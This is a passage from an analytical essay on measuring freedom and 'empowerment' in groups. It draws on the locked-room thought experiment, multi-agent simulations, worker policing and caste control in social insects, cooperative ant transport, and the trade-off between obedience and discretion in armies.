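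In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) uses the philosopher Frank Hindriks's example of a group carrying a piano. Nobody can do his part unless the others do theirs, so no one controls the piano by himself, but together they can carry it upstairs or leave it. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Michael Mann call this sort of gain collective power. The members have this power only if they can actually act together. Schmidt points out that everyone called Schmidt, Schmitt, Schmitz or Smith would be quite powerful if they formed a single body, but that this does not make him any freer.

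The locked room is a problem for anyone who measures a society's freedom by adding up its members' freedom. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) compares it with a room that everyone can leave one after another. Each prisoner seems free to leave in both cases, so the totals are about the same, but the second room is plainly freer. One solution is to count a prisoner as free to leave only if all the others could leave as well. The philosopher John Gray objected that telephone subscribers would then be unfree too, because an exchange can't connect them all at once. In the table's example, if each of the other nine subscribers wants a line a tenth of the time, a caller finds a line free about 95% of the time, so he has little to complain of even though all ten could not call at once.

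Matthew Kramer, another theorist of freedom, looks at which options a prisoner can combine. If the door is open, he can leave without trapping anyone, but in Cohen's room he can leave only by trapping nine people. Kramer gives that second option less weight because it is worth less. Schmidt accepted this answer in his thesis but later found it incomplete, because it covers what a prisoner would do to the others but not what they could do to him. He imagines an innocent person locked up with nine justly convicted criminals, who has to wait two hours before he may leave. Trapping the others would be no moral burden, because they would only be serving their sentences. But for those two hours, his future depends on none of them leaving first.

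Schmidt concludes that the prisoners are less free because each has the power to lock the others in, even if nobody uses it. We can capture this by calculating empowerment under more than one assumption about what the others do. With the door open, a prisoner has 1 bit whatever the others do. In Cohen's room, he has 1 bit if they stay and 0.055 bits if they rush for the key, so a single figure would not show how much he depends on them.

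Carter thinks that measuring each person's freedom individually can already account for most of the unfreedom of Cohen's workers. On his measure, a worker has less freedom than someone born into the middle class, because getting out of the working class takes years of hard work and thrift, which rule out many other options, and the attempt often fails. He adds that Marxists also credit workers with a collective freedom, since together they could overthrow capitalism. In that respect, the workers are more like the people around the piano than the people in the locked room.

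### Agents that interfere with each other

Shah and colleagues studied what happens when agents pursue empowerment side by side. In their model, each agent is like someone sending a message to himself over a crowded radio band. Its actions are the signal, what it later senses of its own state is the message received, and the other agents' actions are interference. When an agent controls a single quantity, such as an angle at one moment, their formula reduces to

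Eᵢ = ½ log2(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

The signal is how strongly the agent's own actions affect that quantity, and the interference is how strongly other agents' actions affect it. The noise is the error in the agent's sensor. Each agent has limited effort and puts it where its actions have the most effect, after allowing for the other agents' actions.

Suppose two agents each have a signal of 15 and noise of 1. If neither affects the other, each has ½ log2 16 = 2 bits. If each receives interference of 4 from the other, each has 1 bit. If the interference rises to 14, each has half a bit. The total falls from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and neither agent gains what the other loses.

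In this formula, interference can only lower an agent's empowerment. A second agent can still help by moving the first agent to a position where its actions have more effect, which strengthens the signal.

The two pendulums joined by an elastic cord show both effects. Each pendulum senses only its own angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. When each acts to raise its own empowerment, a pendulum with a much stronger motor than its partner tends to swing upright and stay there, while the cord restrains the weaker one. If their motors are similarly strong, both can end up upright. Each then has high empowerment, though generally less than a pendulum that dominates its partner. If both motors are too weak, neither reaches the upright position.

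A strong partner that acts to increase its own control is therefore bad for a weak pendulum, but one that acts to help is an advantage. The stronger the helper's motor, the weaker the other motor can be and still bring its pendulum upright. The cord is the same in both cases, so whether one pendulum's control comes at the other's expense depends on the stronger pendulum's goal.

In the flock of 125, self-interested agents kept more empowerment on average than agents that simply lined up, so total empowerment can change even when the number of agents and their surroundings stay the same. Shah and colleagues also tracked a measure of order that is 1 when all agents head the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. It approached 1 among the agents that lined up. It stayed near 0 among the self-interested agents, which started with random headings, gathered into threads and then formed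 a band of two opposed streams whose headings cancelled out. Within each stream, neighbours probably headed in almost the same direction.

A flock doesn't always split when its members act in their own interest. Shah and colleagues compare their result with earlier simulations by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent had a simple eye and tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and lined up. Agents in both studies tried to keep their own options open, but Shah and colleagues counted headings as options, while Charlesworth and Turner counted views. An agent that wants varied views has a reason to stay near other agents, because they are what it sees, but if it wants control of its heading, it has a reason to avoid their influence. Whether such agents form one flock or two streams can therefore depend on how outcomes are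 described.

The run in which a flock of 100 served its leader comes closest to a transfer. Shah and colleagues describe the flock as sacrificing its own freedom of direction. But they don't compare the leader's gain with what the other 99 lost, so we can't tell whether the total stayed the same.

None of these simulations measured the empowerment of the group. Each agent's figure concerns only its own angle or heading. To measure the group's empowerment, a researcher would have to choose outcomes for the whole flock, such as where its centre ends up, and then count how many of them a leader or a shared signal could bring about. An aligned flock might score better than two opposed streams because it moves as one body, but it might also be hard to turn.

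Shah and colleagues suggest instead that a group whose members have high empowerment is easier to steer towards an outside goal, because small signals can then produce behaviour the group would not otherwise show. If so, a group's command empowerment would tend to rise with its members' empowerment, the opposite of what people say about armies. They propose a controller that first raises the members' empowerment and then steers the group towards a goal, but they have not yet built it.

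## Sterile workers in insect colonies and cells in bodies

A honeybee colony can defend a store of honey against robbers and send out a swarm to found a new colony, neither of which a single bee could do. Almost any solitary female insect can have offspring, but while a honeybee colony has a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to lay eggs. The colony therefore seems a strong candidate for a group that gains options as its members lose them.

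But workers can be childless for different reasons. A fire-ant worker has no ovaries, so she lacks the capacity to reproduce. A honeybee worker has ovaries and can lay, but other workers prevent her from reproducing by eating her eggs. The honeybee's situation is more common. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* (2010) reports that workers in most species of ants, bees and wasps keep functional ovaries. These workers can reproduce without mating because their unfertilised eggs develop into males.

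Whether these two workers differ in empowerment depends on the horizon and on what we assume about their nestmates. Suppose a worker can lay an egg or not.

| A worker's empowerment, in bits | Whether there is an egg a minute later | Whether she has a grown son a month later | The same, if nobody killed workers' eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ovaries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ovaries, but nestmates kill every egg | 1 | 0 | 1 |
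| Ovaries, and nestmates kill 70% of eggs | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |

The last row uses a figure from the Asian paper wasp, whose queen kills up to 70% of the eggs that workers lay (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008, *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*). Over a month, the fire ant and the honeybee both score zero. They differ only if the killing stops, because the honeybee then gets her option back and the fire ant doesn't.

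### How childless workers pass on genes

A gene in a childless worker can still spread if she helps relatives who carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition in 1964. Selection favours helping when

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (2018) describes this as the traditional explanation of why workers help, and notes that a queen who mates with several males weakens it.

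Sisters who share a father are unusually closely related in these insects. A male grows from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so he passes the same genes to all his daughters. Two full sisters share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is r = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so two of her workers have the same father about one time in ten, and average r drops to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3.

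Ratnieks and Wenseleers work out how many workers should lay eggs if nobody interfered. Let e be the number who lay and w the number who don't. One more layer would replace a share of about 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons, but the loss of her labour would cut the colony's output of young queens and males by about 1/w. In a large colony, if a worker's own son counts as 1 and a sister or nephew counts as r, the gain and the loss balance when

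(1 − r)/e = 2r/w, and so e/(e + w) = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

The share of workers who lay eggs should therefore be 14% when the queen has mated once, and 54% in the honeybee. Kinship can explain why many workers help, but by itself it would still lead more than half of honeybee workers to lay eggs.

It also leaves the worker's own options unchanged, even though her genes may do as well through her sisters as they would have through her sons.

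### Eggs that nestmates eat

The honeybee figure is so low mainly because of policing, in which workers find and kill eggs that other workers have laid. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs in the species where nestmates killed those eggs more effectively.

They also looked at colonies that had lost their queen. Policing stops in such a colony, and the workers raise a last batch of males before it dies out. About 40% of workers lay in queenless honeybee colonies, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% when there is a queen. So most of the capacity to lay was already there, and at least 400 times as many workers lay once the policing ends. The comparison is imperfect because losing the queen also means that no new workers are coming, so a bee who goes on helping has less and less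 to help with.

In colonies without a queen, fewer workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. But in colonies with a queen, more workers lay eggs in those species, probably because close relatives police each other less.

Policing also makes workers less likely to lay eggs in the first place. A worker gains nothing by spending time on an egg that her nestmates will eat, so over many generations selection favours workers who don't lay. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls this acquiescence. It doesn't require any bee to weigh her chances. Someone who watched only healthy colonies would see workers that never lay, but couldn't tell whether they were unable to lay or had nothing to gain from it. Their behaviour after the colony loses its queen shows which is true.

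In some ants, nestmates attack a worker that lays eggs, and her ovaries may then shrink, so she loses the ability to lay as well as the opportunity. Some workers get around this policing. Parasitic Cape honeybees lay eggs that escape it, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, their mother.

Whether policing benefits the colony depends on why it evolved. A honeybee worker is related to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, by 0.25. She is related to other workers by 0.3, and each of their sons carries a random half of his mother's genes, so she is related to those sons by only 0.15. Genes for eating other workers' eggs could therefore spread even if the colony did not benefit. Policing may instead have spread because it stops workers from wasting effort. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*,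 argued that biologists had neglected this explanation. Across 50 species, they found that relatedness had no apparent effect on how many males were workers' sons.

A larger comparison by Wenseleers and Ratnieks did find an effect of relatedness. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, and 14% in the other species. But workers also police each other in some species where the queen mates only once and relatedness doesn't favor policing, probably because it has other benefits there.

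Queenless colonies suggest that efficiency is at least part of the answer. Work continues, but the workers lay more eggs than they can rear and lose time fighting each other, which is evidence that policing raises a colony's output. A claim about the colony's empowerment would require counting how many different outcomes it could bring about with and without policing, and none of these studies did that.

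### Larvae that adults feed to be workers

A honeybee's larger loss comes earlier, while she is a larva. Adult workers raise a few larvae on royal jelly in large cells, and these become queens. They raise the others in smaller cells and feed them too little to become anything but workers. Only one or two females in ten thousand become queens. Kinship theory predicts that 56% would become queens if larvae controlled their own development, because a female is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters' offspring.

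Control over a larva's caste passes from the larva to the nurse bees that feed it. A nurse that can feed a larva to become either a queen or a worker has 1 bit of control over its caste, and the larva has none. The colony's queen doesn't gain this control, and the colony has no central decision-maker that could.

Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* are a natural exception. Their queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells, each with enough food for either caste, so the adults have little power over which one a larva becomes. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) pooled twelve earlier studies of four species and found that between 5% and 16% of females became queens. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the surplus queens soon after they emerge.

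The paper's title refers to the problem of a shared pasture that each herdsman overgrazes because the others bear most of the damage. Here the shared resource is the workforce. Fewer larvae should develop into surplus queens when the harm falls on closer relatives, and in *Melipona* those relatives are closer when more of the colony's males are workers' sons. The four species ranked in the predicted order, from 15.8% of females becoming queens where all males were the queen's sons to 5.1% where nearly all were workers' sons. With only four species, though, chance would produce a perfect ranking one time in 24.

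Adults might still control caste in a less obvious way. In one of the species, the adults put a scented chemical into the cells, and researchers suggested that it turns larvae into queens. That could benefit the adults if the extra queens took over unrelated colonies nearby. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* tested this idea with genetic markers, and its results favoured control by the larvae.

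*Melipona* supports the claim that controlling members can help the group, since a colony whose larvae determine their own caste loses up to a sixth of its potential workers. The larvae hardly benefit from this freedom either. If we treat a larva's growth into one caste or the other as an action, which is a stretch, the larva has up to 1 bit of empowerment. But one of the two outcomes is nearly always an early death, and empowerment gives both outcomes equal weight.

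Whether a honeybee worker has lost anything depends on when we start counting. The adult never had a queen's body to lose, but the larva she grew from could have become either caste until the food that adults gave it made it a worker. The same is true of a fire-ant worker, since food decides caste in most ants, bees and wasps whose queens and workers differ in build. A honeybee larva that becomes a worker loses the options it would have had as a queen, but it never had any influence over which caste it became.

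### Simpler cells and cheaper ants

Some biologists make the broader claim that the members of a larger whole tend to become individually simpler. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested this on cells. Protists, which are free-living organisms made of a single complex cell, had more kinds of parts than the cells of animals and land plants, and the difference was statistically significant.

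McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, explains why this might happen. A protist has to feed, protect itself and reproduce. A cell in a body can leave most of these jobs to other cells, and selection for economy then strips out the parts it no longer needs. Human red blood cells, for example, have lost all their internal structures.

To count parts, McShea defines a part as a set of elements that interact strongly with each other and only weakly with anything outside the set. Because such interactions are hard to observe inside a cell, he infers them when a structure floats free or differs from its surroundings in material or shape. Even the temporary bulge that an amoeba pushes out counts as a part, because its shape differs from the rest of the cell's surface.

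The number of kinds of parts something has doesn't reliably show how many options it has. A music box may have more kinds of parts than a pocket calculator, but it can play only one tune. McShea does suggest that cells with fewer parts have less autonomy, but he introduces that argument as "vague, hand-waving, and improbable-sounding".

His comparison also uses living protists as stand-ins for the distant ancestors of animals and plants. If those ancestors had more kinds of parts than a modern skin cell, it doesn't follow that the skin cell itself lost any. A red blood cell, by contrast, starts out with a nucleus and expels it as it matures.

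Anderson and McShea made a similar case for insects in *Individual versus social complexity* (2001), a review that drew mostly on ants. They argued that workers in more complex societies tend to be simpler and less able to survive alone. Evidence from ovaries and body shape gives this some support, but evidence from brains is less clear. An ant that can rely on the colony may need less brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain, but living in a large group may also require more communication. Individual workers still have large behavioural repertoires and weigh many facts when making decisions.

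The largest recent dataset comes from *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025), which used X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species, nearly all ants, to measure how much of each body was cuticle, the hard outer skeleton. Cuticle protects an ant against predators, infection and drying out, but it uses scarce nutrients such as nitrogen. It made up between 6.6% and 35% of body volume, depending on the species.

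Across 325 ant species, workers in larger colonies had less cuticle for their size. This held after allowing for common ancestry, diet and climate, and colony size explained more of the variation than any of the other factors. Larger colonies also tended to have larger workers, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that ants built large colonies by shrinking their workers.

Matte and colleagues then asked whether thinner cuticle leads to larger colonies or the other way round. They compared models of each direction on 172 species, using 200 possible family trees. Models in which thinner cuticle led to larger colonies always did slightly better, but never by enough to rule out the reverse. They suspect a feedback loop, in which using less material for each worker's cuticle lets a colony raise more workers, and workers in a larger colony need less armour because the others help defend them. Most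 of their colony sizes come from counts of single nests, which underestimate colonies that spread over several nests.

They also found that lineages with thinner cuticle split into new species faster. Colony size alone showed no such link, so it can't by itself explain these ants' success. The rate at which a lineage produces new species also doesn't measure what any one colony can do.

A worker that takes fewer resources to build isn't necessarily more limited in what she can do. The nitrogen saved on her armour may go into muscle or brain, which could let her do more than her better-protected ancestors. She is more likely to die, but the colony replaces her when she does. The data are therefore better evidence that large colonies can do without any particular worker than that their workers have few options.

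### One informed ant and a heavy load

Experiments on ants that carry food together come closer to measuring control. In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015) put ring-shaped pieces of food several metres from nests of longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 millimetres long. They filmed more than 70 metres of carrying and recorded where each ant held on and when it joined and left.

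When ants carry a load together, those at the front mostly pull and those at the back mostly lift. Ants that have been carrying for a while seem to lose track of where the nest is, probably because the load obstructs their antennae. An ant that has just arrived knows the way, and pulls the load towards the nest for 5 to 20 seconds before becoming an ordinary carrier. A new ant joins roughly every 14 seconds, so on average about one ant is steering at any moment.

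Each newcomer adds about half a bit of information about direction, roughly enough to rule out 30% of the possible headings. This figure measures how much better the load's path matches the way home. The newcomer's empowerment is a different quantity, also measured in bits, which would depend on how many different ways she could make the load go by pulling in other directions.

Gelblum and colleagues built a model to see how one ant can influence so many. Each uninformed carrier feels the overall pull through the load and tends to go along with it, and a single setting determines how strongly. If carriers conform too closely, the load keeps its current direction and the newcomer can't turn it. If each switches between pulling and lifting at random, the load makes little headway. The newcomer has the most effect between these extremes, near the setting that best fits real ants.

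This qualifies the example of the captain and his ten members, where the members complied with the captain's decision and more reliable compliance always gave him more control. Ants that conform too closely follow what the group is already doing, which makes it harder for anyone to redirect the group.

*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025) tested the effect of a leader more directly by having a robot pull on the load with forces as small as an ant's. The load could only swing around a fixed hinge, so it could change direction only by reversing completely. Reversing it took the force of two or three ants, whereas on open ground one informed ant can redirect the load through a series of smaller turns.

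Ants that carry a load together give up very little. Each follows the others for a while, but she can let go, and she may be able to steer again if she takes a new hold. Together they move something none of them could move alone, like people carrying a piano, and control passes from one ant to the next. Other ants carry loads without individual leaders, and *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* (2024) describes one such case.

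*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Feinerman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which ants and people moved a T-shaped load through two narrow gaps, with the puzzle scaled to their size. Ants did better in larger groups. People did better than ants on average because they could grasp the puzzle's layout, but they did no better in larger groups. Some groups of people were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. They fell back on the most obvious moves, much as ants do, and performed worse. The experiment measured success at a single task, so it can't show how many outcomes each group could have reached, but it does show that restricting members can deprive a human group of some of what they could otherwise contribute.

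### What carries over to people

Kinship is the part of the insect case that applies least to human groups. A worker bee who raises her sisters passes on many of her genes, but a soldier who dies for strangers passes on none by doing so. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that coercion in insect colonies usually makes relatives less equal, by reserving reproduction for a few, whereas in human groups it often makes unrelated people treat each other more fairly. In a comparison of 15 small societies that they cite, people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative members more. Such punishment may work like the rule against abandoned trolleys, which left everyone in the warehouse with more options.

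Human groups don't usually build their members for one role either. Wenseleers and Ratnieks remark that suppression in human society never goes as far as it does in bees, whose bodies suit them only for work. A clerk could do his manager's job with some training, and if the firm closed he could do something else. An organisation that limits what such a person does mostly stops him from using abilities he still has.

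People can lose capacities as well, usually because of how others bring them up, and the test that separates the honeybee from the fire ant also applies to them. Before the Civil War, several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Once those laws were gone, people who had learned in secret could read openly, but those who had never learned still needed a teacher.

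## Soldiers: obedience against discretion

A recruit arrives with an adult's full range of abilities, and his army limits him through drill, orders and the threat of punishment. Commanders do this because obedience makes execution reliable. In the ten-member example, the captain's command empowerment nearly tripled once his members had no choice but to comply. But the captain's plan in that example was assumed to work wherever his members carried it out. Real plans often don't suit local conditions, and sometimes only the soldiers there can see that. Giving soldiers discretion lets an army use what they know and their commander doesn't.

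### The bridge and the ford

Suppose a colonel orders a company to cross a river by a bridge. The enemy guards either the bridge or a nearby ford, and the colonel can't see which. The bridge is clear 60% of the time and the ford the other 40%.

If the company's captain always obeys, the company gets across the river 60% of the time. If he may instead scout the river and choose for himself, but picks the wrong crossing 20% of the time, the company gets across 80% of the time. His mistakes lower the success rate by 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percentage points when the order was right, but his good judgement raises it by 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 points when the order was wrong.

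In general, if the order suits local conditions with probability q and the captain errs with probability e, then

strict execution succeeds with probability q, and discretion with probability 1 − e

Strict execution is therefore better when the captain's error rate, e, exceeds the chance that the order is wrong, 1 − q, which here is 40%. A captain who tossed a coin would err 50% of the time, so he only has to judge a little better than chance for discretion to be better. If the order were right 95% of the time, he would have to err less than 5% of the time.

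The captain's discretion can also increase the colonel's control. Suppose the colonel chooses which of four towns across the river the company will occupy, and the company must cross to occupy any of them. The colonel's command empowerment is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 bits if the captain follows the order strictly, and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 bits if the captain may choose the crossing.

This captain must carry out the order but can choose how. If he could also stay behind out of fear, the company would do worse. It would still do at least as well as the strictly obedient company if he stayed behind no more than a quarter of the time, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

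Discretion is less useful when several people have to make the same choice. Suppose three companies must all cross at the same place, and each captain errs independently 20% of the time. All three choose correctly only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, which is worse than the 60% they would achieve by obeying. Two companies would both choose correctly 64% of the time, so discretion is still better for them. The three companies could reach 80% by letting one captain at the river choose for all of them, but then the other two captains would have no more say than they had under the colonel.

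### Soldiers who had lived near the terror

Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, studied how Stalin's repression in the 1930s affected the way Soviet soldiers fought in the Second World War. They expected it to have two opposing effects. A soldier who had seen the state arrest his neighbours would be less willing to fight for it, but also more afraid of what it would do to him if he didn't. In their model, he chooses his effort a to minimise

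(a − (ω − αr))² + δr(ā − a)²

where the second term applies only if his effort falls short of ā, the effort his commanders order. Here ω is how hard he would fight if he had seen no repression, and r is how much he has seen. The numbers α and δ set how strongly repression alienates and frightens him. If the ordered effort is 10 and r, α and δ are all 1, a reluctant soldier who would have given 4 gives 6.5, while a keen one who would have given 13 gives 12. Fear pulls the reluctant soldier up towards the order, and alienation pulls the keen one down towards it.

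To test this, they used 106 million declassified personnel records to reconstruct the wartime careers of 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia. They counted the secret police's pre-war arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace.

Places with many arrests may have differed from other places in ways that also affected how their men fought, so Rozenas and colleagues made two kinds of comparison. First, they compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square, adjusting for ethnicity, age, farmland and distance from roads and local government. Moscow set arrest quotas for regions but left the choice of victims largely to local officials, and within most squares the arrests looked randomly scattered. Second, they made comparisons across the borders between regions with unusually harsh and unusually mild police. The state had redrawn many of these borders shortly before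 the worst of the terror, and places on either side were alike in everything they measured except arrests.

The table shows the estimated effect of moving from a birthplace with no arrests nearby to one with 32.

| Soldier's record | All soldiers | Change, same square | Change, across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
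| Decorated for valour | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Rozenas and colleagues treat deaths and wounds as signs of obedience, and decorations as signs of initiative, because the medals they counted rewarded individual acts beyond what orders required. On that reading, repression made soldiers more obedient and reduced their initiative. Its effect on flight was less certain than the other two effects.

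The same pattern could arise if officers distrusted men from these places, sent them to more dangerous positions and denied them medals. Some evidence counts against this explanation. Men from heavily repressed places were promoted as often as others and were no more likely to serve in the infantry, and unit commanders' files didn't record how many people the police had arrested in a soldier's home district. When Rozenas and colleagues compared men serving in the same unit in the same month, the effects on death and flight remained, but the effect on medals shrank to about a tenth of a point and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that repression increased obedience is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced initiative.

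They also estimated each unit's chance of gaining ground from the share of its soldiers who died, went missing or won medals. Units with more exposure to repression scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher on average, and fewer of them scored very high or very low. Even this small difference is doubtful evidence that they were more effective. The score tends to rise with deaths because the Red Army gained ground more often in battles where more of its soldiers died, but that correlation doesn't show that the deaths helped it gain ground.

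### Secret police behind the line

The Soviet state also used force against its soldiers during the war. An order of August 1941 allowed the arrest of families of men who surrendered. Another order, in July 1942, required every front to organise penal units for men accused of indiscipline and mandated blocking units to detain or shoot soldiers who retreated. Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, measured the effect of such threats by counting the secret police officers attached to each of 1,048 Soviet divisions, month by month.

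When the number of officers in a division doubled, missing men fell by 1.4 percentage points as a share of its monthly losses, and deaths rose by 0.52 points. For an average division, that is about two fewer missing and three more dead each month. The share of soldiers who won medals for valour fell by 0.34 points. Lyall and Zhukov suggest that keen soldiers held back because they feared punishment for departing in any way from what was expected, even by doing too much.

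They also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 secret police officers, and the 90th had one. In October, deaths made up 34% of the personnel records for the 168th and 19% for the 90th. Prisoners made up 4% of the records for the 168th and 20% for the 90th.

The 168th's commander could rely on his men to attack when ordered. His division counterattacked at three places in nine days, while the 90th counterattacked only once in six weeks, partly because its commanders feared that men would slip away during an advance. This is close to direct evidence that compulsion gave a commander more options. But the 168th's commander could also make men advance without acting on what they knew, and he ordered attacks without first shelling the enemy even when he had the guns and his subordinates thought it necessary.

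Soldiers of the 90th won medals at more than twice the rate of those in the 168th, though many in the 90th were fighting to save themselves after their division fell apart. They showed initiative, but it gave their commander little control over the battle.

Lyall and Zhukov then looked at 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking units had fewer missing soldiers but more dead and wounded, and their losses were higher relative to the enemy's. States that used such units won 28% of their wars, compared with 37% for states that didn't. Armies already losing may be more likely to use blocking units, so these figures don't show that the units caused the defeats, but they do make it hard to argue that forcing soldiers to fight generally makes an army more successful.

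### Armies divided before the war

Compulsion adds to a commander's control only when soldiers wouldn't comply willingly, and some states create that unwillingness themselves. In *Divided Armies* (2020), Jason Lyall compared 229 belligerents in 250 wars fought since 1800. As he explained to Mendez-Beck and Leaver, in *Q&A with Members*, he gave each army a score for inequality:

inequality = Σ (ethnic group's share of the army × how badly the state treated that group before the war)

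An army's score reflects how the groups its soldiers come from are treated, from 0 for full inclusion to 1 for violent repression, so an army drawn entirely from violently repressed groups scores 1. Armies with higher scores had more desertion and defection, suffered heavier losses relative to the enemy's, and were more likely to use violence against their own soldiers. Revkin (2022), in *The Costs of Social Inequality for Military Effectiveness*, reports that extreme inequality was associated with a 75% predicted probability of losing more men than the enemy and of mass desertion.

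Lyall attributes this to three changes in how soldiers behave. Men from mistreated groups see less reason to risk their lives for the state. Soldiers from mistreated and favoured groups trust each other less, so they share information more slowly. Mistreatment also strengthens the ties within a group, which helps its members escape together.

His example is the Mahdi state, in what is now Sudan. The Mahdi united many tribes in an army that drove out Egyptian and British forces by 1885. After the Mahdi died, his successor repressed many of those tribes but kept conscripting their men, until nearly two-thirds of his soldiers came from groups he had repressed. When Britain invaded in 1896, large numbers deserted or changed sides, and he had some of his own soldiers killed to make the rest fight.

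Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-11*, debated these findings with Lyall. Alexander Downes pointed out that a quarter of the most equal armies still lost more men than they killed, and more than a fifth suffered mass desertion, so equality doesn't guarantee good performance. Yuri Zhukov objected that Lyall doesn't account for inequality in the opposing army when he compares armies. Austria-Hungary may have looked good against Russia partly because Russia's army was also divided.

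Differences between the studies and their settings may explain why Lyall's results seem to conflict with those from the Red Army, where men from repressed places were, if anything, less likely to flee. Rozenas and colleagues compared soldiers within one army that punished flight severely, while Lyall compared whole armies, many of which were less able to catch deserters. Stalin's police also chose many victims almost at random within a district, so the victims' neighbours probably had less of a shared identity to organise an escape around.

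### Orders that leave the method open

Many modern armies try to ensure that soldiers carry out orders reliably while still using their local knowledge. The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) describes this approach, in which a commander sets the objective and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

The commander's intent states the purpose of an operation, the key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. The manual recommends keeping it short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. The commander also assigns resources and sets any essential coordination. In 1864, for example, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources. Grant asked to see Sherman's plan but left him free to do the work "in your own way".

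Under the doctrine, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they should then ask their commander. If there isn't, or if they can't reach him, they have a duty to depart from their orders when doing so serves his intent and the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. For example, a captain who finds the enemy on the bridge should try the ford, but he may not call off the crossing because he thinks it isn't worthwhile.

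The US Army's example is the invasion of Sicily in 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their targets. They couldn't have carried out their original orders, but they knew the purpose of the landing, so small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communications and set up roadblocks. Some German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the true figure.

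Commanders keep tighter control when units have to act together. Helicopters landing troops need exact timing, for instance, but the troops may need much less direction once on the ground. This fits the river example, where discretion helped one company but hurt three that had to choose the same crossing. The doctrine also calls for tighter control over units with less training or trust, which presumably make mistakes more often.

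Doctrine sets out what an army wants its officers to do, but practice may differ. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) acknowledges that recent decades "typified centralization at all levels" even though the service's doctrine favoured decentralised execution. Before the army revised its manual in 2019, General Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

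### Conscripts, volunteers and what victory protects

A volunteer and a conscript in the same trench may have equally few options that day, since both face punishment if they leave. Their options differ over a longer period. Someone who can choose among eight occupations, including soldiering, has 3 bits of empowerment over what he does for the next few years. If the state drafts him and the only alternative is prison, he has 1 bit. A volunteer temporarily gives up the option to leave, but he could have chosen any of the other seven occupations when he enlisted.

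The difference between conscription and voluntary enlistment matters morally even if it doesn't decide battles. Revkin reports that, according to Lyall, this difference wasn't enough to explain how well armies fought. Conscripts may fight willingly, and Lyall argues that members of disadvantaged groups sometimes do so when they believe service will win them better treatment. But their presence in an army isn't evidence that they consented. The Red Army conscripted Central Asians and threatened them with violence if they failed to fight.

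Soldiers may also regain options if their side wins. Suppose a citizen will have sixteen ways of life open to him after a victory (4 bits) and four after a defeat (2 bits). If conscription raises the chance of victory from 30% to 70%, his average rises from 2.6 bits to 3.4. But a dead soldier has no options, so a conscript gains on average only if his chance of dying is below about 24%. This ignores what he gives up while he serves. A civilian gains the full 0.8 bits without the soldier's risk of dying.

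A single soldier barely changes the odds of victory, so each would keep more options by staying at home while others fought. This is one argument for compelling everyone to serve, and it also supports the warehouse rule against abandoned trolleys. Unlike the warehouse workers, though, some soldiers have to die for the others' benefit.

The argument also depends on what victory would protect. Soviet soldiers learned during the war how cruelly Germany treated civilians and prisoners. Defeat therefore threatened far more than a change of government, but victory also preserved the state that had arrested their neighbours.

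### Two armies and one valley

Rivalry can lead both sides to restrict their members without giving either side an advantage. Suppose two states face each other across a valley, and each general can order an attack or leave the valley alone. An attack succeeds half the time if the armies are equally strong. If only one side conscripts its young people, its attacks succeed 80% of the time and the other side's succeed 20% of the time. A failed attack leaves the valley as it was, so a general whose attacks succeed with probability p has command empowerment of

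log2(1 + p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p))

Each young person has 3 bits of choice over occupations if free and none if conscripted, assuming that nobody can refuse.

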